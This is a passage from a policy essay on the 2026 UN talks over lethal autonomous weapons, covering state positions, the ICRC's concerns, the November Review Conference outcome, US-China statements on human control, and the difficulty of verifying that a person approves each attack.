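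The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, found two further gaps in the July 2026 draft. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The draft also no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A drone sent to attack the bus might arrive after the soldiers have left, but a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian vehicle.

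Delegates argued until the last evening about which weapons to cover. In den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on the purpose its designers had in mind. The Pentagon, by contrast, looks at how it intends to use a weapon. In den Bosch also explained that attacks on a "specific group of targets" are excepted if the people planning the attack identified the group themselves, for example as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon picks among them, the weapon counts as autonomous. The Pentagon draws a similar distinction, and both leave doubt about a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

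### What each side wants

The United States rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. An officer who planned a mission carefully could meet this standard even if nobody could influence the weapon after launch. The United States also wants voluntary norms rather than a treaty.

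Russia argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. It said in a 2024 paper, cited by the legal news site JURIST, that the talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

China has said it would accept a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In papers it gave the experts in 2018 and 2022, China said the features of an unacceptable weapon included being impossible to stop once started, killing indiscriminately, and being able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Such a ban would not cover a drone with a working off switch, even if the drone chose every target itself.

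Ukraine has stronger reasons than most countries to keep its options open, because it is fighting an enemy that appears to use such drones already. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine has nevertheless restricted its own drones' attacks on people.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restricts the rest. It says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, because the weapon would have to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons.

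The *Statement on Box V* (2026) from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, goes further and holds that accountability is possible only "if there is meaningful human control over weapons systems". The Kabul strike is consistent with this, because the statement claims only that control is necessary. But the strike shows that a treaty could secure human control and still leave a family with nobody to question. The December text would not help such a family much, since it relies on each state's "internal mechanisms" to investigate possible crimes, as when the Air Force investigated the Kabul strike.

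### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so its supporters needed the convention's Review Conference in November to grant that mandate. In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol due in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

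Both plans had wide support. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

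Decisions in Geneva require consensus, so those numbers were not enough. After talks that ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the members agreed that the experts would draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

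The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that states should reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". Afterwards, it called the agreement diluted.

The Swiss have a point, since the previous mandate required only elements of a possible instrument. But the deferral suits the opponents. They can help to weaken the text for two years in the name of consensus, then refuse to make it binding. Supporters could take the text elsewhere, as the governments that banned anti-personnel mines did in 1997. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but one that had little effect on the competition that worried Sparrow, because the United States and Russia would not join.

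### What the United States and China have told each other

The United States and China have also discussed human control directly. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign an agreement.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). China said more generally in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms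 race has a new front* (December 2026).

| Statement | In writing? |
|---|---|
| People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Yes, in both governments' accounts |
| AI stays under human control (2026) | Yes, in China's account |
| People are always involved in military decisions made with AI (2026) | No, only in Bessent's remarks |

The broadest promise about weapons is thus the least well documented. Even if both leaders made it, "involved" could describe an officer who approves every strike or one who switches on a swarm. The nuclear promise is clearer and easier to make, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

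### Could anyone verify human control?

Even if governments agreed that a person must approve every attack, the rule would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Defining weapons by capability, as In den Bosch does, helps less than it seems to. If a drone's capability means what its present software can do, an army can change the drone's status with an update just before a battle. If it also includes what the drone could do after an update, the definition might cover most drones with terminal guidance.

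The December text does not provide for inspections. States would review their own software changes if these significantly affected how a weapon selects or attacks targets, and would share their review practices only if they wished. Türkiye also stated for the record that nothing in the final report should require anyone to hand over source code or training data.

Inspections alone would not solve the problem, because an army could install forbidden software after the inspector left. They would, however, have a good chance of exposing a hidden stock of drones that already carried it. If a share *f* of an army's drones had the software, an inspector who examined *k* drones at random would find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 2% of the drones had it and the inspector examined 100, the chance would be about 87%.

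A treaty could restrict hardware instead, since computers are harder to replace than code. But the small computer that lets a drone choose a target also lets it follow one that a pilot has chosen. Few armies would give up this terminal guidance while their enemies were jamming their signals. A ban on targeting people raises a similar difficulty, because a drone may need to recognise people to avoid them.

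Records of attacks are more promising. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that armed forces store evidence of the operator's role in each attack and give a treaty organisation a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attack. If someone questioned a strike, the organisation could ask for the file and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. An army could still leave illegal attacks out of the records, but a wreck with no matching file would be evidence against that army.

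Such records could prove that someone pressed a button, but to show that the approval was more than nominal, they would also need to include what the operator saw and how long the operator had to decide. Armed forces guard this information because an enemy could use it to learn how they find targets and how quickly they can strike.

A rule may still change what armies do even if nobody can fully verify compliance. Officers would train under it, lawyers would cite it, and manufacturers might find it harder to export weapons that broke it. Horowitz complains that a misunderstanding of American policy has held back autonomous weapons, so an actual rule could do at least as much. But it would have the most effect on governments that least expect their enemies to cheat. A country under attack, with jammed radios and too few pilots, would have a strong motive to remove the human approval step and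 a good chance of hiding that it had done so.
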